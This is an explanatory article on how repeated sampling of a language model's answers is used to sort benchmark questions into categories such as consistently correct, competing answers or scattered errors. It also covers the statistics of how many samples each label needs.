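# Classifying questions by how a language model's answers vary across repeated samples

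## Why a model gives different answers to the same question

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it answers a question by producing the answer piece by piece. Its answers to the same question may differ only in wording, or in substance. People usually test these models with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key (the answers counted as correct), and report the percentage right. That percentage doesn't show how the answers to each question vary across attempts. A model that scores 60% may get the same 60% of the questions right on every attempt, or it may get every question right about six times in ten.

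To tell these cases apart, a tester asks the model each question many times and looks at the pattern of answers. The model may always be right, repeat one mistake, split between two answers, or give many different ones. Researchers classify questions by this pattern because it offers clues to whether a wrong answer comes from uncertainty, a systematic error or a fault in the question. A *sample* is one independent answer, given with the settings unchanged and none of the model's earlier answers in the prompt. The *answer distribution* is the share of samples that give each distinct final answer to one question.

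### Drawing text one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text before the next step. In ordinary use the decoder picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five.

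A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probabilities spread. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, work this through for a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
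|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column. As T falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, the model in the toy example would look up the order on every run, even though the other three tokens share more than a third of the probability at T = 1.

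An answer distribution therefore belongs to a model at a particular temperature, and a tester who compares two distributions needs to know both temperatures, which has become harder. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. Moonshot AI lists the temperature of its kimi-k2.6 model as fixed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the temperature setting but ignores it. When a tester reports that the settings of such a model were unchanged, the temperature is whatever the provider has chosen.

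### How one token can change the final answer

Most random draws change only the phrasing. A few change the content of what follows, because every later token depends on the ones already written. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the tokens where this happens in answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They went through one answer token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they swapped it in, let the model finish the text 30 times from there, and tallied the final answers.

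In one physics question, the correct answer was 8.9 m/s². At the first digit, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. In the traced response, it wrote "9" and went on to 9.8 m/s², and from then on nearly all continuations gave that wrong answer. In another question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most common among the continuations until the 34th token. There the response named Mia Sara instead, with a false birth date, and almost none of the later continuations gave the correct answer.

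A statistical test found at least one such abrupt change in 43% of the tested questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many subjects, in 27% of those from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in none from a simple coin-flip task. The test used about 30 questions per task and an old model, so the percentages matter less than the mechanism. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found similar forks in a small Llama model. In one problem, the model left the birthday host out of the count when it wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends", but reached a correct solution when it wrote "invited" there instead. The researchers produced that switch by altering the model's internal activity, so the example shows where a fork occurs but not how often random sampling would take each branch.

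Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer and can correct themselves along the way, but an early mistake can still lead to a wrong answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 64 samples on each of 60 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with two small open reasoning models. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 38 of the 60 questions had both right and wrong answers among the 64 samples. When the first reasoning step pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was much more often wrong too.

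Hard questions could partly explain that correlation, since they produce both bad first steps and bad endings, so the researchers also planted errors. They took the model's own correct closing summary, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Then they made the model continue from this text as if it were its own first step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the unaltered summary and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. These two models were therefore far from reliable at correcting themselves, though a nearly finished solution with one false number is probably more misleading than an ordinary slip, and larger models may recover better.

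### Why runs at temperature 0 still vary

Most commercial services can return different text for the same question even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

The answers differ because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, which can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. The totals differ in the last digit in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but agree in the 32-bit format FP32. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and its software chooses the order of addition partly by the size of the batch, which changes with the load on the server. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab names this as the primary reason for the variation, in an article that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. The problem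 persists in late 2026, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this account in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times each at temperature 0 through commercial services, and on some tasks the best and worst runs differed by up to 15% in accuracy. When they ran one of these models, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output stopped varying.

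A rounding difference matters only when two tokens nearly tie. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. The two texts diverged from that point, as they do after a random draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

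The texts diverge far more often than the scores do. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B greedily on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, under 12 combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size. In BF16, over 90% of the problems produced different texts somewhere among the 12 runs, against 2.2% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 was only about 1 percentage point. (On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, it was about 9.)

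So a tester who repeats a question at temperature 0 learns about near-ties between tokens and server conditions, but little about how the model spreads its probability across possible answers. A model that gives the same answer ten times at temperature 0 could still give a different one a third of the time at temperature 1.

### Reading off the answer and grouping the samples

Two samples rarely match word for word, so a tester has to reduce each one to a final answer and then decide which answers count as the same.

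For maths, testers commonly instruct the model to put its answer in a marked box, which a program then reads. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also appends "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by an opened box, so that the model only has to fill it in. Bigelow and colleagues used a second language model to read each text and return a short answer. Some samples may contain no answer, for instance because the text hits a length limit. If 12 of 20 samples answer A and 2 have no answer, A's share is 12/20 = 0.60 if the tester counts those 2 and 12/18 = 0.67 if the tester drops them.

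Exact matching works for grouping answers that are option letters or whole numbers, but it fails on free text, where "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are different strings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual entailment instead, in which a language-inference model checks whether each answer implies the other. By this test "in 1848" and "in the 1840s" are different answers, because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. The paper compares 16 answers per question, which make 120 pairs, and a single wrong result can split a group of answers that mean the same thing.

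A third method is to have another language model judge the answers. Tan and colleagues use a judge to decide whether an answer matches the key, but they use the entailment test to measure agreement between samples. The two methods can conflict, because the judge may mark two answers correct that the entailment test has put in separate groups.

The rule for deciding whether two answers match can change the measured agreement from almost none to almost total. Atil and colleagues counted the questions on which all ten runs agreed, first by exact text and then by extracted answer, which treats "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" as the same. On a task that asks for the funniest misspelling of a band or film title, GPT-4o's runs agreed on 95.2% of questions by extracted answer and on 0% by exact text. On college mathematics the figures were 50% and 0%, so on half the questions the runs differed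 in the answer itself, not just the wording. They caution that many of their extraction rules are hard-coded, and another tester's rules might give somewhat different numbers.

### The basic measures on one tally

Suppose a tester samples a model's response to the same question 20 times. After extraction and grouping, 12 responses give answer A, 7 give B and 1 gives C, so the answer distribution is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

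The *modal answer* is the one the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. Here it is A. *Agreement* is the share of samples that give the modal answer, which here is 12/20 = 0.60. A *majority vote* takes the modal answer of several samples as the final answer, so here it returns A. Despite its name, it doesn't require that answer to appear in more than half of the samples.

*Entropy* measures how widely the whole distribution spreads. With pᵢ as the share of answer i,

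H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.442 + 0.530 + 0.216 ≈ 1.19 bits

Entropy is 0 when all samples agree. For three answers, it can reach log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, when each takes a third of the samples. Entropy can differ even when agreement is the same. If the 8 samples outside A all gave B, entropy would fall to 0.97 bits, and if they gave eight different answers, it would rise to 2.17 bits, but agreement would be 0.60 in both cases.

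None of these measures uses the answer key. The *solve rate* does: it is the share of samples on one question that match the key. The same tally gives two different solve rates, depending on which answer the key lists:

| | Key lists A | Key lists B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 12/20 = 0.60 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| Agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | 1.19 bits | 1.19 bits |
| Majority vote | A, correct | A, wrong |

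The model behaves the same way in both columns. Agreement measures how concentrated the answers are, and they can be concentrated on a wrong answer, which a majority vote would then select. If the key contains only one answer and the same rule is used to group answers throughout, the solve rate is at most equal to agreement, because the group containing the keyed answer can't be larger than the largest group.

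All of these figures depend on how the answers are grouped. Suppose A is one half, written as "1/2" in 6 of its 12 samples and as "0.5" in the other 6, while all 7 samples for B write "1/3". Exact matching treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, so the tally becomes 7, 6, 6 and 1. The modal answer is now B, agreement drops from 0.60 to 0.35, and entropy rises to 1.79 bits. If the answer key lists "1/2", the solve rate halves to 0.30 and the majority vote becomes wrong.

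## The categories and how they are defined

A simple scheme sorts questions into three categories. A question is *consistently correct* when nearly all samples match the answer key, and *mostly incorrect* when most samples do not. It has *two competing answers* when two answers account for most of the samples and neither is clearly more common. The labels come from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which studies errors by small open models and uses more than these three categories.

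The three categories are based on two different properties. "Consistently correct" and "mostly incorrect" depend on the solve rate, which is how often the model is right. "Two competing answers" depends on how the samples are distributed across different answers, which a tester can see without an answer key. As a result, some questions belong to two categories and others to none. If 9 of 20 samples are right and the other 11 all make the same mistake, the question is mostly incorrect and also has two competing answers. If 15 are right and the other 5 make various mistakes, the model is usually but not consistently right, and the question fits none of the categories.

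"Mostly incorrect" also covers both questions where the model keeps repeating one wrong answer and questions where it gives many different ones. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 samples per question from Mistral-7B-Instruct. When they asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, which is correct, once. When they asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different names, and only one sample had the correct one, Frederick Forsyth. The solve rate is about 3% on both questions.

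### The grid

Separating the two questions gives a grid. The rows describe how the answers are distributed, and the columns show whether the keyed answer is among the most common ones. Each cell has an example tally of 20 samples.

| Shape of the answers | Keyed answer among the leaders | Keyed answer not among the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all samples agree | Consistently correct (19 right, 1 wrong) | Consistently wrong (19 make one mistake, 1 right) |
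| One answer clearly leads | Usually right, with lapses (15 right, 5 assorted mistakes) | Usually the same mistake (15 make it, 5 give other answers) |
| Two answers compete | Right against wrong (10 right, 9 make one mistake, 1 other) | Wrong against wrong (10 make one mistake, 9 another, 1 right) |
| Scattered | Keyed answer as common as any other (3 right, 17 spread over nine mistakes) | Keyed answer rare or absent (0 right, 20 spread over twelve mistakes) |

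"Mostly incorrect" covers the right-hand column, the scattered cell on the left, and any split between correct and incorrect answers in which the keyed answer appears in fewer than half of the samples. Tan and colleagues call mistakes that a model repeats across samples "self-consistent errors."

A tester needs the answer key only to choose a question's column. Correcting an error in the key can therefore change the question's column but not its row.

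Other researchers have built smaller versions of the grid. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines consistency and correctness into five statuses, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) crosses "sure" and "unsure" with right and wrong. Entropy alone can't replace the rows. Xiao and colleagues point out that shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 have almost the same entropy (about 1.37 bits) as shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, although two answers tie in the first case and one clearly leads in the second.

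### Grades based on correctness alone

An earlier scheme used only the grid's solve-rate axis. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it hallucinate. The test first required establishing which facts the model, Google's PaLM 2-S, had already learned.

The model answered each question with ten different sets of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set, it gave one greedy answer and 16 random ones at temperature 0.5, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 random answers per question. A fact was HighlyKnown if all the greedy answers were right (24% of the questions) and MaybeKnown if only some were (23%). It was WeaklyKnown if no greedy answer was right but at least one random answer was (17%), and Unknown if the model never gave the right answer (36%).

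The grades helped predict the effects of training. When training was stopped at its best point, a model trained only on MaybeKnown facts got 43.6% of the test questions right, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts and 37.5% for Unknown ones. But the grades don't reflect what the wrong answers were. When the question was where Benedict is located (Hubbard County, according to the answer key), the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The grade would still have been Unknown if all 170 answers had been Louisiana. The worked examples also changed between prompts, so part of the variation comes from the prompt rather than random sampling.

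### Adding the shape of the wrong answers

Orgad and colleagues counted three things in their 30 samples, drawn at temperature 1: how many different answers appeared, how often the right one did, and how often the most common wrong one did. From these counts they defined five types:

- Consistently correct: at least half of the samples are right. One subtype is always right and the other has occasional errors.
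- Consistently incorrect: at least half of the samples give the same wrong answer. In one subtype the right answer never appears, and in the other it appears at least once.
- Two competing: the right answer and a wrong one each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by at most 5.
- Many answers: more than 10 different answers appear.
- Refuses to answer: the model declines in at least half of the samples.

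Their "consistently correct" is much looser than "nearly all samples" and includes questions that the model usually gets right. "Mostly incorrect" is narrower here than in the three-way scheme. It covers only the subtype in which the same wrong answer appears in at least half of the samples and the right answer also appears.

The researchers let the types overlap on purpose, so that a question can show several patterns. One of their examples asks which letter appears in no US state's name. The model gave the correct answer, Q, 15 times and X 15 times. They list the question under two competing answers, but by the written rules it also qualifies as consistently correct and consistently incorrect.

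Another example in the "many answers" category is an arithmetic problem about a skyscraper's anniversary. The right answer, 95, came up 14 times, and no other answer came up more than twice. A majority vote would get this question right, so it has little in common with the question about *The Kill List*.

The five types cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A question with two common wrong answers can fall outside them. For example, if two wrong answers appear 14 times each in 30 samples and the right answer appears twice, the question fits none of the types because neither wrong answer reaches half of the samples, the right answer is too rare to count as a competing answer, and there are only three different answers.

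### Five trials and the position of the options

A model may repeat an answer on a multiple-choice test because of the answer's position in the list. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) reports a large position effect in Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. Its accuracy on MMLU questions was 67.0% with the options in their usual positions and 53.3% when the researchers put the right answers only in the positions the model chose least often.

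They therefore rearrange the options before they classify anything. They send the model 1,000 prompts that ask it to choose between meaningless options, and record the share pᵢ of choices that go to each position i. Then they draw the position of the right answer at random, with probability

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/pⱼ)

so that the right answer lands more often where the model seldom looks. Suppose a model picks four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The right answer then goes to them with probabilities of 12%, 16%, 24% and 48%. If the model ignored the content and chose purely by position, it would be right Σpᵢqᵢ = 19.2% of the time. With n options, this figure can never exceed 1/n. Plain random shuffling would give exactly 1/n, here 25%, so the method goes beyond removing the advantage and works against a model with a strong preference.

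A second step tends to place the wrong option closest in meaning to the right answer far from it in the list. A language model identifies this option by comparing numerical representations of the options. The step then picks one of the free positions at random, with probability proportional to e^d, where d is the position's distance from the right answer. If the right answer is first of four, the similar option goes second, third or fourth with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%.

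Jeong and colleagues then ask each rearranged question five times and sort it into one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct answer | Right in all 5 trials | 337 | 398 |
| Preferred correct answer | Right in 3 or 4 trials | 82 | 19 |
| Preferred distractor | Right in 1 or 2 trials | 47 | 24 |
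| Consistent distractor | Wrong in all 5 trials | 34 | 59 |

The counts are for 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The paper's text gives 96 and 104 for consistent correct answers, which doesn't match its table. The number of questions with at least three right answers hardly changed, from 419 to 417, but far fewer questions had mixed results. The researchers conclude that the model answers more confidently once position no longer helps it. But some of the new consistent errors may come from position bias. The arrangement stays fixed for all five trials, so a model that chooses by position will still repeat its answer, and the method makes that answer more likely to be wrong. The paper also lists both temperature 1 and greedy decoding as its settings, so it is unclear whether the trials were random samples.

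The table assigns patterns by solve rate alone, although the patterns seem to combine correctness with how the answers are distributed. Five wrong answers spread across three options are labeled "consistent distractor", but the paper's prose requires the same option all five times. Two right answers and three different wrong ones are labeled "preferred distractor", which implies that the model prefers a wrong option, even though its most common answer is the right one.

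### Eight runs out of ten

In *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models* (*Critical Care*, 2025), Workum, Volkers and colleagues gave five models 100 exam questions on intensive-care medicine, ten times each. They counted a question as consistent if at least 8 of the 10 runs gave the same answer, then used the answer key to divide the consistent questions into correct and incorrect.

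The paper states those two figures as percentages of the consistent questions only. Converted to numbers out of all 100 questions, the results are:

| Model | Consistent and correct | Consistent and incorrect | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 11 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 24 | 26 |

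The choice of denominator matters most for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its published "consistently correct" score is 67.6%, but it was consistently correct on only 50 of the 100 questions.

This scheme separates a repeated mistake from inconsistent answers, which the five-trial rules can't do. But it groups everything below 8 of 10 together, so a model that is right 7 times in 10 falls in the same category as one whose answers scatter. The runs also used temperature 0, so even Mistral Large's perfect consistency shows little about how its answers would vary under random sampling.

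### A precedent from physics teaching

Physics teachers had a similar problem with exam scores long before language models. Bao and Redish (2001), in *Concentration analysis*, noted that a score leaves out how the wrong answers are distributed, which can reveal whether students share a misconception. For a question with m options and N students, of whom nᵢ choose option i, they defined a concentration factor:

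C = √m/(√m − 1) × (√(Σnᵢ²)/N − 1/√m)

C is 0 when the answers spread evenly over the options and 1 when everyone chooses the same one. If 100 students split 50, 10, 30, 5 and 5 across five options, the square root of the summed squares is 59.6, and C is 1.81 × (0.596 − 0.447) ≈ 0.27.

They then gave each question two letters, one for the score and one for the concentration. A score below 0.4 is low (L), one above 0.7 is high (H), and the rest are medium (M). For concentration, the boundaries are 0.2 and 0.5. A low score with high concentration (LH) indicates one dominant misconception, a low score with low concentration (LL) looks close to guessing, and medium on both (MM) indicates two popular ideas.

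They tried this on 778 engineering students who took the Force Concept Inventory, a 29-question test of basic mechanics, before their physics course. The scores on questions 2 and 24 were almost the same, at 0.33 and 0.34, but C was 0.50 on question 2 and only 0.08 on question 24. On question 2, 66% of the students chose the same wrong answer, which matches a familiar belief that the larger or more active object exerts the larger force.

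The codes are coarse. On question 18, 63% of the students gave one wrong answer and 23% gave the right one, but the question's low score and medium concentration give it a code that the paper describes as "two possible incorrect models". This can happen because C measures how concentrated the answers are, not how many leading answers there are.

C also depends on the score, because when nearly everyone is right the answers must be concentrated. Bao and Redish therefore defined a second measure, G, which applies the same formula to the wrong answers alone. Whatever the score, G is 1 when all the wrong answers are the same and 0 when they are spread evenly over the wrong options. On question 9, the share of students in traditional classes who answered correctly rose from 24% to 49% over the course, while G rose from 0.29 to 0.55, meaning that the remaining wrong answers had become more concentrated.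 Many students had stopped choosing a wrong option that left out the upward push of the surface, but 38% still chose one that included this push along with an imaginary force in the direction of motion.

G measures whether the model repeats one mistake or scatters its wrong answers, which the label "mostly incorrect" doesn't show. It needs a fair number of wrong answers, since a single wrong answer always gives G = 1. Bao and Redish also recommend at least five answer options and consider the method of little use with three or fewer. Researchers, including McDermott, Gilhooly and colleagues, still use it for standardised tests of physics concepts.

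### From many students to many samples

The formulas carry over to a language model if samples take the place of students, but the results mean something different. Each student in a class usually answers once, so an even split between two options may mean that the class has two groups who would each give the same answer again, or that individual students would switch between the two. When 20 samples from one model split evenly, there are no groups, because the same model produced both answers and could give either one on the next run.

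Agreement among a model's samples also carries less weight than agreement among students. When 66% of 778 students make the same mistake, more than 500 people have made it, perhaps because everyday experience suggests it. Twenty identical samples show only what one model tends to answer. A tester would have to ask many different models to get something closer to a class, though models trained on similar text may also share mistakes.

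How concentrated a model's answers are also depends on the temperature, so lowering that setting alone could move a question from "two popular ideas" to "one dominant misconception". The wrong options in a physics test of this kind come from research into how students reason, which helps a teacher interpret a popular mistake. A repeated mistake is harder to explain on a benchmark whose wrong options have no such research behind them.

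### The same answers under different rules

Applying the schemes to the same answers shows how they differ. Suppose a model answers three questions with five options each, and its answers fall in exactly the shares below, however many samples a scheme requires. On the first question, the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. On the second, it spreads its answers evenly across the options. On the third, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time.

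| | Repeated mistake | Even spread | 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 80% for one | 20% for each of four | 40% for one |
| Three-way scheme | Mostly incorrect | Mostly incorrect | Two competing answers, if 60–40 counts as close |
| Orgad and colleagues, 30 samples | Consistently incorrect | Two competing | Consistently correct |
| Jeong and colleagues, 5 trials | Preferred distractor | Preferred distractor | Preferred correct answer |
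| Workum and colleagues, 10 runs | Consistently incorrect | Not consistent | Not consistent |
| Bao and Redish | One dominant misconception (C = 0.68) | Near random (C = 0) | Two popular ideas (C = 0.50) |

The repeated mistake and the even spread have the same solve rate, so the five-trial rules can't distinguish them. Orgad and colleagues would classify the even spread as "two competing" because the right answer and a wrong one appear 6 times each, even though three other answers also appear 6 times each. Their category for many answers requires more than ten different answers, which a five-option question can't produce.

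The 60–40 split counts as consistently correct under one scheme and not consistent under another. With 17 right answers and 13 wrong ones instead of 18 and 12, it would also meet the rule for two competing answers. The papers also define "consistently correct" differently. Orgad and colleagues require a solve rate of at least 50%, Workum and colleagues at least 80%, and Jeong and colleagues 100%.

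## How many samples it takes to place a question in a category

The cut-offs in these schemes, whether 50%, 80% or 100%, apply to the answers a tester happens to collect. But the tester wants to know the *true solve rate*, the share of right answers the model would give over an unlimited number of samples. With few samples, chance alone can put a question in the wrong category.

### What a perfect run shows

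Suppose the true solve rate on a question is 0.8. If the samples are independent, the chance of exactly k right answers in n samples is

P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. Five right in five therefore has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.328. Under Jeong and colleagues' five-trial rules, this question would count as a consistent correct answer 33% of the time, a preferred correct answer 61% of the time and a preferred distractor 6% of the time.

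A perfect run gives a lower bound on the model's true solve rate for a question. If that rate is p, the probability of n right answers in n samples is pⁿ, which equals 5% when p = 0.05^(1/n). A perfect run is less likely at any lower rate, so this value is a one-sided 95% lower bound. By symmetry, a run with no right answers gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Samples | All right: true rate above | None right: true rate below |
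|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Putting the bound above 0.95 takes 59 right answers in 59 samples, and 0.99 takes 299 in 299.

Some published labels rest on only a few samples. *FAITH* (2026), a method for making models more factual, treats six wrong answers in six as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, on the grounds that a model with a solve rate of 0.5 would miss all six only 0.5⁶ = 1.6% of the time. But a model with a solve rate of 0.3 would miss all six 12% of the time.

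These calculations assume that the samples are independent draws with a constant solve rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on a small Llama model that had answered 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The solve rates varied between sessions only slightly more than chance would produce (a correlation of about 0.0007), so the assumption looks safe when the prompt and settings stay fixed.

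### Telling a 60/40 split from an even one

Deciding whether two answers compete takes more samples than spotting a very high or low solve rate. Among the n samples that give either of the two answers, the observed share of the first answer has a standard deviation of 0.50/√n if the split is even and √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n = 0.49/√n if it is 60/40.

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a leader when the observed share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from one half. To detect a 60/40 split 80% of the time (80% power), the true share of 0.60 must lie another 0.84 standard deviations past that threshold:

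0.10 = (1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49)/√n

n = (1.39/0.10)² ≈ 194

So the tester needs about 190 samples. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the split's distance from 50/50, so a 55/45 split takes about 780 samples, a 70/30 split about 47 and an 80/20 split about 20.

Checking after every sample can reduce the average number of samples needed. *ConSol* (2025) keeps a running score for the two most frequent answers, multiplying it by 1.2 when the leader appears and by 0.8 when the runner-up does. Those factors compare a 60/40 split with an even one (0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5), although the paper writes the alternative as 0.5001. With the standard thresholds for 5% false alarms and 80% power, such a test would need roughly 95 samples on average if the true split were 60/40, compared with about 150 for a one-sided test with a fixed sample size. This assumes that the tester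 names the likely leader in advance, since picking it from the data makes false alarms more common.

Another approach is to compute the probability that the leader is truly ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) starts by treating every possible share for the leader as equally likely. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the leader's share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. A tally of 12 to 8 gives an 81% probability that the leader is ahead, and 60 to 40 gives 98%. This probability can be high even when the lead is small, because it doesn't measure the size of the lead.

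Guarantees that hold whenever the tester stops require many more samples. The stopping rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying the wrong modal answer. It can't stop before the 53rd sample even if all samples agree, so at the paper's limit of 20 samples it never stops early. In *BARS* (2026), a similar method with 1,000 draws never certified a leading answer whose gap over the runner-up was 0.2 or less, as in a 60/40 split. At a gap of 0.4 it certified 5% of cases, and quadrupling the draws raised that to only 13%.

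### KScope: four tests in a row

Xiao and colleagues' KScope, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, replaces fixed cut-offs with statistical tests. They define a question's *modes* as the answers that tie for the highest probability, and use them to define five statuses:

| Status | Modes |
|---|---|
| Consistent correct | One mode, the right answer |
| Conflicting correct | Several modes but not every option, with the right answer among them |
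| Absent | Every option equally likely |
| Conflicting wrong | Several modes but not every option, without the right answer |
| Consistent wrong | One mode, a wrong answer |

Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so Xiao and colleagues infer the modes from samples. For a question with three options, the tests run in this order, at a 5% significance level:

1. **Invalid answers.** A binomial test checks whether the model refuses or answers outside the options more than half the time. If so, the status is absent. With 100 samples, this takes at least 59 invalid answers. Otherwise the tester drops the invalid answers and continues.
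2. **Uniform guessing.** A multinomial test compares the valid answers with equal shares for all options. If it finds no significant difference, the status is absent.
3. **Conflicting answers.** Likelihood-ratio tests check whether a pair of options tied for the lead fits the data better than equal shares do. There are three possible pairs, so each test has to meet a stricter threshold (the Bonferroni correction). If several pairs pass, a standard measure of fit picks one, and if none passes, the status is absent. With more than three options, the tester repeats this step to remove the unlikely ones.
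4. **Consistent answer.** Two one-sided binomial tests check whether either of the remaining two answers leads the other. If one does, the status is consistent. If neither does, it is conflicting. The answer key then settles whether it is correct or wrong.

The KScope paper applied its method to nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. It drew 100 samples per question at temperature 1, spread across 20 paraphrases. The four datasets contained 6,212 comparisons of cancer treatments (Hemonc), 1,000 medical research questions (PubMedQA), 3,596 Google queries (NQ) and 6,119 questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). For NQ and HotpotQA, GPT-4o supplied two wrong options per question.

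When the models answered from memory, consistent statuses were more common than conflicting ones, and most conflicts included the right answer among the modes. Within each family, larger models gave consistent correct answers more often. The Llama models did so most often, followed by Qwen and then Gemma. Some results did not fit these patterns, such as the smallest Gemma model's high share of absent statuses on the cancer questions.

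The researchers then added a passage containing evidence for the right answer. The share of consistent correct answers rose for every model and dataset, most on HotpotQA and least on Hemonc. In a few cases, the passage also led to more random guessing. Shortening the passage while keeping its content and key words helped further for every status except consistent wrong. For questions with that status, adding details of the source, such as the journal and date, worked better. Together, the two changes raised the rate of successful corrections by 4.3% on average.

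### KScope's labels depend on the sample size

In KScope, "absent" and "conflicting" can both result from a test that finds no significant difference. With few samples, a test often misses a difference that exists. Suppose a model gives three options in shares of exactly 50%, 30% and 20%. The p-values below, from standard approximations for the first two tests, show how its label changes:

| Samples | Tally | Step 2 | Step 3 (threshold 0.017) | Step 4 | Label |
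|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10, 6, 4 | 0.25 | not reached | not reached | Absent |
| 50 | 25, 15, 10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | not reached | Absent |
| 100 | 50, 30, 20 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.02 | Consistent |

The question goes from "absent" straight to "consistent", although half of the samples disagree with the modal answer throughout.

A 60/40 split between two answers also changes category as the number of samples grows. At 50 samples (30 to 20), the one-sided p-value in step 4 is 0.10 and the label is conflicting. At 100 samples (60 to 40), it is 0.028 and the label is consistent. Xiao and colleagues mention a correction for multiple tests only in step 3. Dividing the 5% threshold between the two tests in step 4 would lower it to 0.025, and the label at 100 samples would go back to conflicting.

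Without that correction, a tally of 59 to 41 is enough at 100 samples. A question with a true 60/40 split reaches that margin 62% of the time, so repeating the experiment could easily give it the other label. A question with a true even split reaches it in one direction or the other about 9% of the time.

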